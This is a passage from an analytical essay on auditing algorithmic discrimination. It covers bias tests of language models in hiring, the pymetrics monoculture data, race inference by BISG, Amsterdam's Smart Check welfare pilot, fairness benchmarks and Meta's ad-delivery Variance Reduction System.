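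That warning matters more now that recent models often pass tests based on names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models released over three years and found that the direction of bias had reversed across generations. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a difference by race or gender after correction for multiple testing. A candidate's position in a list had an effect about as large as, or larger than, any demographic difference they measured.

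However, their prompts were minimal, and Karvonen and Marks had found that gaps could appear once prompts included realistic details about the employer. In the obvious tests, where four candidates had identical records, the models always ranked them equally and, when asked the purpose of the request, usually identified it as a test of fairness or bias.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, likewise found no statistically significant differences in 1,386 comparisons across 17 models after correcting for multiple comparisons, although they could not rule out sizeable differences in decisions about opioids. They advise auditors to measure how often a model changes its answer when given the same prompt again. In one earlier study they cite, a clinical system gave different answers in 8.7% of repeated pairs. If changing the name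 alters 8% of such a system's decisions, the name may have had no effect.

Models can often identify an applicant's ethnic or cultural group from an anonymised CV. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), open-weight models did so about 76% of the time overall, and every time when the clues were strongest.

For *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) generated 60,884 CVs whose mix of traits, education and experience follows US population statistics. To get more information from comparing groups, they divided each gap in scores into three parts. One part runs through qualifications, another runs through stand-ins for the trait (name and home state), and the remainder is a direct effect. In 6 of 120 cases, the direct and indirect effects cancelled out, so the overall gap was close to zero. In another 6, the gap ran only through qualifications, and in 6 more it ran only through name and state.

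They also found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 cases where the CV did not state or show the trait. Since the model saw only the CV, some clue in it must have produced that effect, so the boundary between "direct" and "through a stand-in" is uncertain. Still, the method addresses whether the gap has an acceptable reason, which a simple group comparison does not.

### A vendor's tool, position by position

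An auditor who has chosen to compare selection rates must still decide which decisions to count together. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black people apply for each of two jobs.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 50% | 70% | 0.71 |
| Job B | 70% | 50% | 0.71 |
| Both jobs together | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |

In each job, the ratio of the groups' recommendation rates is below four-fifths, but pooling the jobs hides both disparities. Pooling can also create a disparity that exists in neither job. Suppose the system recommends 70% of applicants from every group for job A and 30% for job B. If 80% of white applicants apply for job A and the rest for job B, while 80% of Black applicants apply for job B and the rest for job A, the pooled rates are 62% for white applicants and 38% for Black applicants.

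Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found the first kind of error in real data in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. They obtained records from pymetrics, a vendor whose software scores people on how they play online games. The records cover about 3.4 million people who submitted 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database. The models recommended the roughly 58% of applications that scored 0.5 or more, and employers were unlikely to consider the rest.

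The company tried to remove bias from every model, so the study is also evidence about mitigation. Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. Every impact ratio was above 0.8, as the company's own researchers had already reported.

The researchers then examined each position separately. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested.

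| | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them | Extra recommendations at the top group's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.9% | 11,513 |
| Asian applicants | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.7% | 29,320 |

(Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives the 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but in the paper they are shares of applications.)

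Bommasani and colleagues argue that each position should be analyzed separately, because US guidelines assess discrimination job by job and a vendor's clients are different employers. This is persuasive, since applicants are affected by disparities in the positions they apply for, not by the average across all 1,746. A vendor therefore can't support a claim of successful mitigation with one impact ratio for all its clients.

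The study has no results for the same models without the mitigation, so it does not show whether the mitigation helped. The researchers also had no information on who was hired, how well the games predict performance, or whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to one of the four racial groups. The researchers expect this made them undercount adverse impact, but applicants who state their race might also differ from those who don't in ways that bias the rates.

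### The same people rejected repeatedly

Bommasani and colleagues also asked whether sharing a vendor leads employers to reject the same people. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each decision had been independent, with the average rejection rate of about 42%, the figure would have been roughly 3%. Among those who applied for ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, but that is only about 21 of 522 people.

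One cause is that pymetrics stored a person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so a poor session could count against someone in several applications. In a simulation that ran 939 applicants through 495 models, every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 models. But applicants who chose among plausible positions would have needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

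The researchers contrast this with an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, repeated rejection was about as common as it would be if the companies decided independently. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the fictitious applicants were designed to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so careful employers acting independently would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of applicant quality.

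*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) offers a different reply to the worry about shared algorithms. If several firms use the same ranking and each hires its top remaining candidate, people rejected by the first firm move up the list for the next. That doesn't help applicants who score below a fixed cut-off like the one at pymetrics, because their scores don't change when others are hired. Group comparisons would miss this harm if the people shut out came equally from every group.

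### Small groups and combinations of traits

Dividing decisions by position leaves fewer people in each comparison. Bommasani and colleagues used a standard test of whether chance could explain a difference between two selection rates, *s*₁ and *s*₂:

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √(*s*(1 − *s*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups and *s* is their combined selection rate. A *z* of 1.96 or more counts as significant. If an employer selects 60% of men and 40% of women, with 100 people in each group, *z* is 2.83. With 30 in each group, it is 1.55. If the employer reported only whether its disparity was significant, a drop in applicants could therefore make it appear to have solved the problem.

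*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) measured how subgroup size affects the detection of disparities by planting a gap of 15 percentage points in a subgroup. The test detected the gap in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120. When a test finds no disparity in a small group, the paper recommends treating the question as unresolved and looking at other evidence, such as which features the system uses.

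Dividing people by combinations of traits makes groups smaller still, but ignoring those combinations can hide a disparity, just as pooling jobs can. Suppose an employer selects 60% of white men and Black women but 40% of white women and Black men, with equal numbers in each group. The selection rate is then 50% for each race and each sex.

In the pymetrics data, 26% of Black applicants' applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black applicants as a whole. When the researchers grouped applicants by both race and sex, 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and the figure for Black men was 35%. Part of the increase may be a statistical artefact, because each group is compared with the group that has the highest selection rate, and that rate tends to be higher by chance when there are more and smaller groups.

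*KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, found its largest gaps in groups defined by combinations such as race and type of insurance. The smallest of these groups had only 30 to 45 patients, and the audit had no planned significance tests for them. The paper reports these gaps as descriptions rather than findings, which is the right way to treat large gaps among so few people.

### When race has to be inferred

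Many lenders and employers don't know their applicants' race. The standard US method for estimating it is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) describes as established in fair-lending audits. It combines how common a surname is in each group with where people of each group live:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

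Suppose a population has only two groups, and 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black. An applicant with that surname lives in a neighbourhood that contains 1 in 10,000 of the country's white residents and 4 in 10,000 of its Black residents. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures for each group gives a white-to-Black ratio of 0.6 × 1 to 0.4 × 4, so the applicant has a 1.6/2.2 = 73% chance of being Black. The calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each racial group.

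*ℓBISG* (2026) explains that assigning each person to one group, such as labeling this applicant Black, can bias estimates of disparity, and that using the probabilities instead can avoid this. Even random labeling errors distort the result. If two equally large groups have true approval rates of 70% and 50%, and the auditor randomly mislabels 15% of each group as the other, the measured rates are 67% and 53%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14.

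Errors in inferred race are not random. *STRATA* (2025) reports an error rate of 15.1% for BISG on Florida voters and notes that it often misclassifies members of minorities in affluent areas as white. It also cites research on small-business lending in which such errors biased the measured approval gap by up to 43%. A more accurate method doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) reports only a weak relationship between a method's accuracy and the quality of its disparity estimates.

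If a lender tries to reduce bias by removing postcodes from its model, approvals will change mostly according to where applicants live. If the auditor also uses location to infer race, the measured gap could shrink by more or less than the real one. The auditor should use the same method before and after the change, and check the result against a sample of applicants who have stated their race.

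## Whether an improvement found in testing lasts in live use

Amsterdam's welfare model shows that a successful test can mislead even a careful organisation. The city chose a measure of disparity, tested the model on real applications and corrected the bias it found. In the live pilot that followed, the disparity largely reversed.

### How Smart Check worked

Caseworkers in Amsterdam send suspicious welfare applications to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon applicants and in some cases visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and less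 bias.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its documentation. Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from its features, so staff can see how much each one raised the score. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

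The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled "investigation-worthy" or not, and admitted that these labels were open to interpretation. The cases were also unusual, because a caseworker had already found each one suspicious. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

The city chose to measure fairness by the share of all people in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly across groups. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model show how much this choice mattered.

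| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. Even if the two groups had scored equally on the city's measure, honest applicants would have faced unequal risks of being flagged. The figures imply that 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants did not warrant investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, an honest Dutch applicant would have had a 26% chance of being flagged and an honest non-Dutch applicant a 34% chance.

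In 2022 the city ran the model on the previous year's applications, and experts re-investigated the applications it flagged. This had no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

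The city then measured its caseworkers' errors in the same way. These showed the opposite pattern, affecting women and Dutch nationals more often.

### Reweighting the training data

The city reweighted the training data to correct the model. Reweighting changes how much each record counts during training but doesn't alter the record itself. The city gave more weight to Western applicants who had warranted investigation and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to everyone else.

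A standard formula takes the number of people expected in each category if nationality and label were unrelated, and divides it by the actual number. The following invented example has 100 people in each group.

| Training cases | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 40 | 50 | 1.25 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 60 | 50 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 50 | 0.83 |
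| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 40 | 50 | 1.25 |

After weighting, half of each group counts as investigation-worthy. The model therefore gains less by giving high scores to features that are merely common among non-Western applicants. The city needed people's nationality to compute the weights, but the finished model doesn't use it.

Reweighting does not work equally well on all types of model. In *Comprehensive Validation on Reweighting Samples for Bias Mitigation via AIF360* (2023), it removed a gap in error rates from decision trees but left a gap in selection rates. The bias of several other types, including logistic regression, appeared unchanged.

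In Amsterdam, bias mitigation seemed to succeed. The model now wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

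Lighthouse Reports found drawbacks that this summary left out. The gap in the share of flags that were wrong had grown, as had a gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that balancing the data by migration background would not guarantee fair treatment for groups such as migrant women.

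### The pilot and the decision to stop

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. This time the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators than the old process had, and its flags were about as likely to be justified as before.

The city's own evaluation was more favourable. According to the summary on Openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. This is hard to reconcile with the journalists' account, because if the model flagged more people and was right about as often, it must have wrongly flagged more of them. The city and the journalists may have used different baselines. Lighthouse Reports says the model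 fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which would have ruled out a direct comparison, but according to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed the same applications.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The council agreed the following April. In March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients, had asked the city to stop because it considered the system disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

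The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. It went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that this too meant choosing a biased process.

### What could explain the reversal

The cut-off is the easiest problem to identify. A model trained on cases more than half of which warranted investigation will tend to score ordinary applications too high, and Lighthouse Reports concluded that a cut-off of 0.56 was too low for live use. This would explain the excess of investigations, and raising the cut-off would have reduced it. The low cut-off less readily explains why the errors moved from one group to another, but it may also have contributed to that, since moving a cut-off can change which group is worse off, as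 it did with the Texas teaching applicants.

The applicants may also have changed. The city chose its weights to offset a pattern in old investigations, and if that pattern was weaker among people who applied in 2023, the same weights would have overcorrected. The city could check this by running the original model on the pilot applications. If that model also wrongly flagged more Dutch applicants, the cause would lie in the new applications or in how investigators judged them. If it still wrongly flagged more non-Dutch applicants, the weights would be the more likely cause. Investigators would have to check anyone flagged only by the original model to find out which of those flags were wrong.

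A third possibility is that the investigators were quicker to clear women and Dutch nationals. A flag counts as wrong when investigators conclude that the application did not warrant investigation, so these groups would show more wrong flags whoever did the screening. The pilot's disparity was indeed in the same direction as the caseworkers'. But human experts also judged the flags in the 2022 test, which showed the opposite pattern, so their standards would have to have changed by the pilot, perhaps because their findings then had consequences. Having two investigators judge the same applications independently would show how much the labels depend on the investigator.

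Finally, the reversal could be partly chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, which is 22% more. The *z* statistic would be 1.40, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. With rates of 20% and 24.4%, the same relative gap, it would be 2.12, which is above the threshold. The city's verdict of "inconclusive" is therefore compatible with the journalists' report of a reversed bias, because a gap can appear in the data and still be too uncertain to support a conclusion about the model.

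The published evidence is not enough to tell which of these explanations is right. European data protection law kept the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to the city, which ran them and returned totals for each group. Totals at one cut-off do not show what would have happened at another. The city also failed to reproduce its original training and test split, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its earlier bias report by more than rounding error. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, and the overall pattern was the same.

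### How well tests of language models predict their use

Smart Check had at least been tested on real applications before the pilot. Developers often test language models on invented questions instead. One of the best-known sets is the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), which gives the model a short scene and asks a question that invites a stereotype, such as whether a girl or a boy is better at maths. In many items, the scene doesn't contain the answer, so the model should say that it can't tell.

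Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) note in *Bias in Language Models* that Google tested PaLM 2 on BBQ and that Anthropic reported an improvement from Claude 1 to Claude 2. They call such benchmarks "trick tests" because hardly any user would ask a model to guess a child's ability from so little information. A BBQ score in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model, is evidence about the model's outputs, but it does not measure disparities in any employer's decisions or in who gets a job.

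Lum and colleagues examined whether trick tests predict bias in more realistic tasks. They adapted existing tests that use isolated sentences, for example by measuring whether a male or a female word is more likely to follow "accountant is". They then had the same models write bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a given job, profiles of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English. For each of 40 occupations, they generated 30 or 64 texts per task and counted how many were about men and how many were about women. They scored both kinds of test on distance from an even split, overall lean towards men, and agreement with stereotypes.

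Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three trick tests. On the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected by chance. Four versions of Google's Flan-PaLM showed a similar lack of agreement between the trick tests and the realistic tasks. The realistic tasks did not agree much with one another either, so low bias in bedtime stories would be a poor predictor of low bias in user profiles.

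Seven models are too few to prove that trick tests never predict anything, and BBQ was not among the tests compared. The researchers also wrote their own prompts instead of collecting real ones. But the ranking changed when the task did, even though the models and the kind of bias stayed the same. A vendor should therefore have to show that its benchmark predicts bias in the use it is selling the system for.

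Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, tested how language models' output affected a simulated hiring decision. They generated 250 CVs for a social work job and made four versions of each, with names typical of white, Black, Asian and Hispanic applicants. Five small language models summarised the CVs, and another model played a hiring manager who read only the summaries.

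The researchers first scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording they reproduce. Each model's scores for the four groups were within 0.02 of each other, and Llama-2-7B had the highest average, so a developer might well have chosen it. But the simulated manager invited white candidates at a rate about 5% higher than Black or Hispanic candidates when it used Llama-2-7B's summaries. The largest gap was below 2% when it used Gemma-2-2B's.

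A third model's summaries of the same CV under two names show how this can happen. The summary for "Diego Hernandez" got a better ROUGE score than the one for "John Harris", 0.42 against 0.33. But John's summary was longer and more positive, and only John got an interview.

When Llama-2-7B summarised the CVs without names and the researchers added the names afterwards, the gap shrank considerably. This suggests that most of the bias came from the summaries rather than the simulated manager. Gemma would have scored better on measures suited to the job, such as the length and tone of a summary and its mentions of reliability. The researchers present the experiment as an illustration, because a language model acting as a manager may not choose as a person would.

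They also tested red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, often with questions written by another language model. They compared four chatbots for offensive answers about women, using seven models to write the questions. Llama3-8B looked the worst overall but the best when Mistral-7B wrote the questions. A developer who ran only the Mistral-7B test could have released Llama3-8B believing it was the best of the four.

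Conversation length also mattered. Gemma-2-9B seemed less discriminatory than Gemma-2-2B on single questions, but it behaved worse than Gemma-2-2B when the question came within a longer conversation about mathematics or health. This resembles the hiring experiments in which realistic details about an employer brought a racial gap back.

### Real conversations

OpenAI had access to a large store of real conversations, which outside researchers lacked. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, used it to study whether ChatGPT treats users differently according to their names. They took the first message of a conversation and generated new answers as if the user had been called, say, Mary or John. They then used a language model to assess whether the difference between two answers reinforced a harmful stereotype.

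Random variation can produce such pairs, because the same model may suggest nursing one time and medicine the next. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes. The study covered six models, two genders, four racial groups and 66 common tasks across millions of conversations.

For gender, the average net rate was below 0.1% across random English prompts, and the quality of answers did not differ significantly. But the older GPT-3.5 Turbo had a rate above 2% when users asked for a story, while every other model stayed below 1% on every task.

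The study also compared models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards preferred answers. Across four models and tasks, bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after this stage. This is useful evidence about mitigation because the prompts came from actual users, although the training had many aims besides reducing bias.

These models are now old, and the study concerned people who ask a chatbot for help with their own CVs, not job applicants whose CVs an employer gives to one. The 66 tasks covered only about a third of prompts. The method replays only the first message, so it would miss a difference that emerges later in a conversation. Human raters largely agreed with the automated judgments about gender but less so about race. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that they could not determine the real-world effects of the differences they found.

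### Drift and how often to check again

Disparities can change even when nobody changes the model. Engineers call this drift when it results from gradual changes in the people or conditions the system deals with. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, where analysts use a vendor's platform to find and shortlist candidates. In 2017 the shortlisting rate was about 6.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. By 2022 the gap was 1.3 points, although the records contain no sign of retraining or deliberate intervention.

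The gap narrowed partly because the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to about 9%. Halving both groups' rates also halves the gap between them, so with roughly equal numbers of women and men, that alone would have reduced the gap to about 3.3 points. Women's relative position also improved, with the impact ratio rising from roughly 0.69 to 0.87. If the vendor had installed a bias correction in 2018, it could have claimed credit for the whole trend.

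Monitoring only an overall figure may also miss a disparity at one stage of hiring or in one type of job. Over the five years, women made up 51.5% of the agency's registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which was not a significant difference. But for full-time jobs, the shortlisting rate was 9.00% for women and 11.87% for men, an impact ratio of 0.76.

Galdón-Clavell argues for continuous monitoring alongside periodic audits, since an audit in 2017 and another in 2022 would have reached opposite conclusions. Monitoring depends on records that the agency did not keep. The agency could see the gap narrow but could not find out why, because nobody logged which search terms analysts used or which candidates the platform left out, employers did not report back systematically on the people they interviewed, and the vendor did not disclose how its matching worked.

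No single retesting interval suits every system. A system needs a new test after any change to the model, the prompt, the cut-off or the application form, and an employer can keep a fixed set of applications for these tests. If the vendor updates its model without notice, the employer has to repeat the test on a schedule to catch the change. Testing on the same applications can't detect a change in the applicants, so the employer must also count live decisions.

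The number of applicants determines how soon those counts become informative. Amsterdam would have needed about 3,200 people of each sex, four times as many as in the example above, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between wrongly flagging 10% of men and 12.2% of women. At the pilot's pace, that would have taken a year or more. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted another 12 months.

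Checking more often raises the chance of a false alarm. If an auditor tests a fair system every month on new data and treats each result significant at the 5% level as an alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. A stricter significance level for routine checks would reduce that chance, and the auditor could follow up any alarm with a larger test.

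## Whether the people affected end up better off

An employer can't learn what happened to applicants just by counting its software's live decisions, because recruiters usually decide whether to follow them. Suppose the software recommends 60% of men and 50% of women. The ten-point gap remains if recruiters follow every recommendation, narrows if they also advance some of the rejected women, and widens if they mostly advance rejected men instead.

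### What human reviewers do with a model's advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations using simulated AI recommendations, and controlled how strongly these favoured one racial group. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made them up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit stereotypes about race and status. The participants were not hiring for their own firms, so they had less reason than a real recruiter to question the advice.

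Field studies show that reviewers can also offset a disparity. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a model scores calls about possible child abuse or neglect, and call screeners decide which families to investigate. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the screeners' decisions with those the model would have produced alone. Investigation rates for Black and white children differed by 9 percentage points, compared with an estimated 20 if the model had decided alone, which the county never let it do. The smaller gap doesn't show that the screeners chose the right families to investigate.

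De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied the same county in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. A technical fault had made the tool display some wrong scores, and the screeners were less likely to follow those than the correct ones. They had information from the call and experience of similar cases, which may be why they resisted bad advice better than Wilson and colleagues' participants did.

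In Kentucky, judges' responses to a risk score added to a racial gap in bail decisions. A 2011 law required judges to consider the score when setting bail and made release without a cash payment the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that judges overrode this default more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that the gap also grew because judges in rural, mostly white counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges elsewhere. The gap could have grown in these ways even if the score had treated both groups equally.

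A vendor's assurance that a human makes the final decision is weak evidence that the decision is fair. An auditor has to compare the model's recommendations with the final decisions for each group and find out how often reviewers overrule the model in each direction.

### The case against Meta

In online advertising, no human reviews the system's decisions before they affect people. An advertiser chooses an audience, and the platform's software decides which members of it see the advertisement. Meta made the best-documented attempt to correct such a system, after years of complaints about housing advertisements on Facebook.

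ProPublica reported in 2016 that Facebook's tools could let advertisers discriminate. Three years later, the company settled with civil rights groups and a trade union. Facebook's *Doing More to Protect Against Discrimination in Housing, Employment and Credit Advertising* (2019) announced that advertisers in these three fields could no longer target people by age, gender or postal code.

Those rules restricted advertisers, but Facebook's software still determined who saw each ad. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that the audience can be skewed by race or sex even when the advertiser's targeting is neutral. For instance, the software predicts who is likely to click and shows the ad mostly to them.

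In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids discrimination in housing and in advertisements for it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* describes this as the government's first case against algorithmic bias under that law. It challenged three practices:

- Meta let advertisers include or exclude users by protected traits.
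- It offered a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, partly on the basis of protected traits.
- Its delivery software relied partly on protected traits to decide who in the chosen audience saw a housing advertisement.

The Justice Department alleged disparate treatment, because Meta designed algorithms that relied on protected traits, and disparate impact, because the algorithms affected groups differently. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled the same day. According to Reuters (2022), it agreed to pay $115,054, the highest civil penalty the law allowed. It also agreed to stop using the lookalike tool for housing and to build a new system that would make the people who saw a housing advertisement more closely match the audience the advertiser had chosen.

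### How the Variance Reduction System works

Meta launched the Variance Reduction System (VRS) for US housing advertisements in January 2023. Its target is the "eligible audience", the users who match the advertiser's choices and have seen at least one advertisement on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Meta calculates each group's share of this audience and gives more weight to users who see more advertisements. It then compares that share with the group's share of the impressions, or times the new advertisement appeared on someone's screen. The "variance" is half the sum of the differences:

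variance = ½ × Σ |share of eligible audience − share of impressions|

Suppose the eligible audience is half men and half women, but 40% of impressions go to men and 60% to women. The variance is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1, so Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions from women to men to match the audience. Statisticians use the word "variance" for a different measure.

The calculation for race uses four groups. If the eligible audience is 50% white, 20% Hispanic, 20% African American and 10% other, and the impressions split 60%, 15%, 15% and 10%, the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0) = 0.1. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and infers race from surnames and postal codes.

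The formula measures only what Meta's delivery adds to the advertiser's choices. If an advertiser picks an area where 80% of the eligible audience is white, an ad that gets 80% of its impressions from white users has a variance of zero.

To reduce the variance, the system changes bids. Whenever a user opens Facebook, advertisements compete in an automated auction for the space on the screen, and the one with the highest total value wins:

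total value = bid × estimated chance that the user acts + quality score

Advertisers normally set a budget and let Meta bid for them. Suppose Meta bids $2 to show a woman an advertisement for a flat, estimates a 2% chance that she will click, and gives the advertisement a quality score of 0.01. The total value is 2 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.05, so the advertisement loses to a rival with a total value of 0.055. If women have so far received too few impressions, the VRS might multiply the bid by 1.25. The total value then rises to 2.5 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.06, and the woman sees the advertisement. The system can also lower bids for users in a group that has received too many impressions.

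The part of the system that chooses whether to raise or lower a bid doesn't receive the user's sex or race. It uses a list of numbers that summarises the user, together with the latest measurement of variance. It has learned from past data which adjustment usually reduces the gap. Advertisers can't see the adjustments or what they cost.

### Targets, results and the reviewer

The settlement's measure of the system was "coverage", the percentage of housing advertisements whose variance is at or below a threshold. The following figures come from two reports by Guidehouse, the consultancy that reviewed Meta's compliance, and are for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions.

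| Variance | Target, April 2023 | Reached, early 2023 | Target since end of 2023 | Reached, early 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.5% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 82.9% |
| Race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 64.3% |

Meta met every target in both periods. The periods aren't quite comparable, because the figures from 2024 onward also include advertisements that started running before the period began. Even in early 2024, about one in six of these advertisements had a racial variance above 10%. The targets also set a level to reach, not an improvement over delivery without the system.

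Meta proposed Guidehouse as reviewer and pays for its work, and the Justice Department agreed to the choice. For its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), Guidehouse recalculated the variance and coverage from the totals it received for each advertisement, broken down by sex and estimated race. Its results matched Meta's to a tenth of a percentage point. Guidehouse had no data on individual users, so it tested Meta's procedures on an invented dataset with ten million combinations of surname and postal code and 10,000 advertisements.

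Guidehouse's review found that a software fault had made some of Meta's audience samples too small until mid-January 2024, that Meta had left out some advertisements labelled with more than one category, and that some impressions were missing from the calculations. Guidehouse recalculated coverage using pessimistic assumptions about all three problems, and Meta still passed, though narrowly in one case. For advertisements with at least 300 impressions, coverage for race at the 10% threshold fell from 81.4% to 80.3%, against a target of 80.1%.

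Guidehouse could not find out independently who had seen the advertisements. Imana and colleagues point out that it relied on Meta's counts, ran no test advertisements, and received no information about costs. The Justice Department described the arrangement more favourably. The agreement required Meta to provide any information necessary to verify compliance, and the court could resolve disputes over access. The department had concluded that the system would substantially reduce the variances, and a US attorney called the settlement a new standard for addressing discrimination through machine learning.

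In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Roy Austin, then Meta's vice president of civil rights, presented the system as a way to distribute advertisements more fairly while protecting users' privacy. He acknowledged that approaches to fairness in advertising were still evolving, but wrote that Meta could not wait for consensus. In 2023, Meta went further than the settlement required by extending the system to employment and credit advertisements in the United States.

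### Testing the system from outside

Imana and colleagues tested the VRS by buying advertisements and running each one twice, once labelled as a housing advertisement, which switches the system on, and once without the label. Because Meta can reject housing advertisements that lack the label, they instead advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They expected the hair product advertisement to reach mostly Black women and the golf advertisement to reach mostly white men.

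They drew their audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which list race and sex. Each audience had 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Each advertisement ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions on average. Six advertisements, two traits and three audiences gave 36 pairs.

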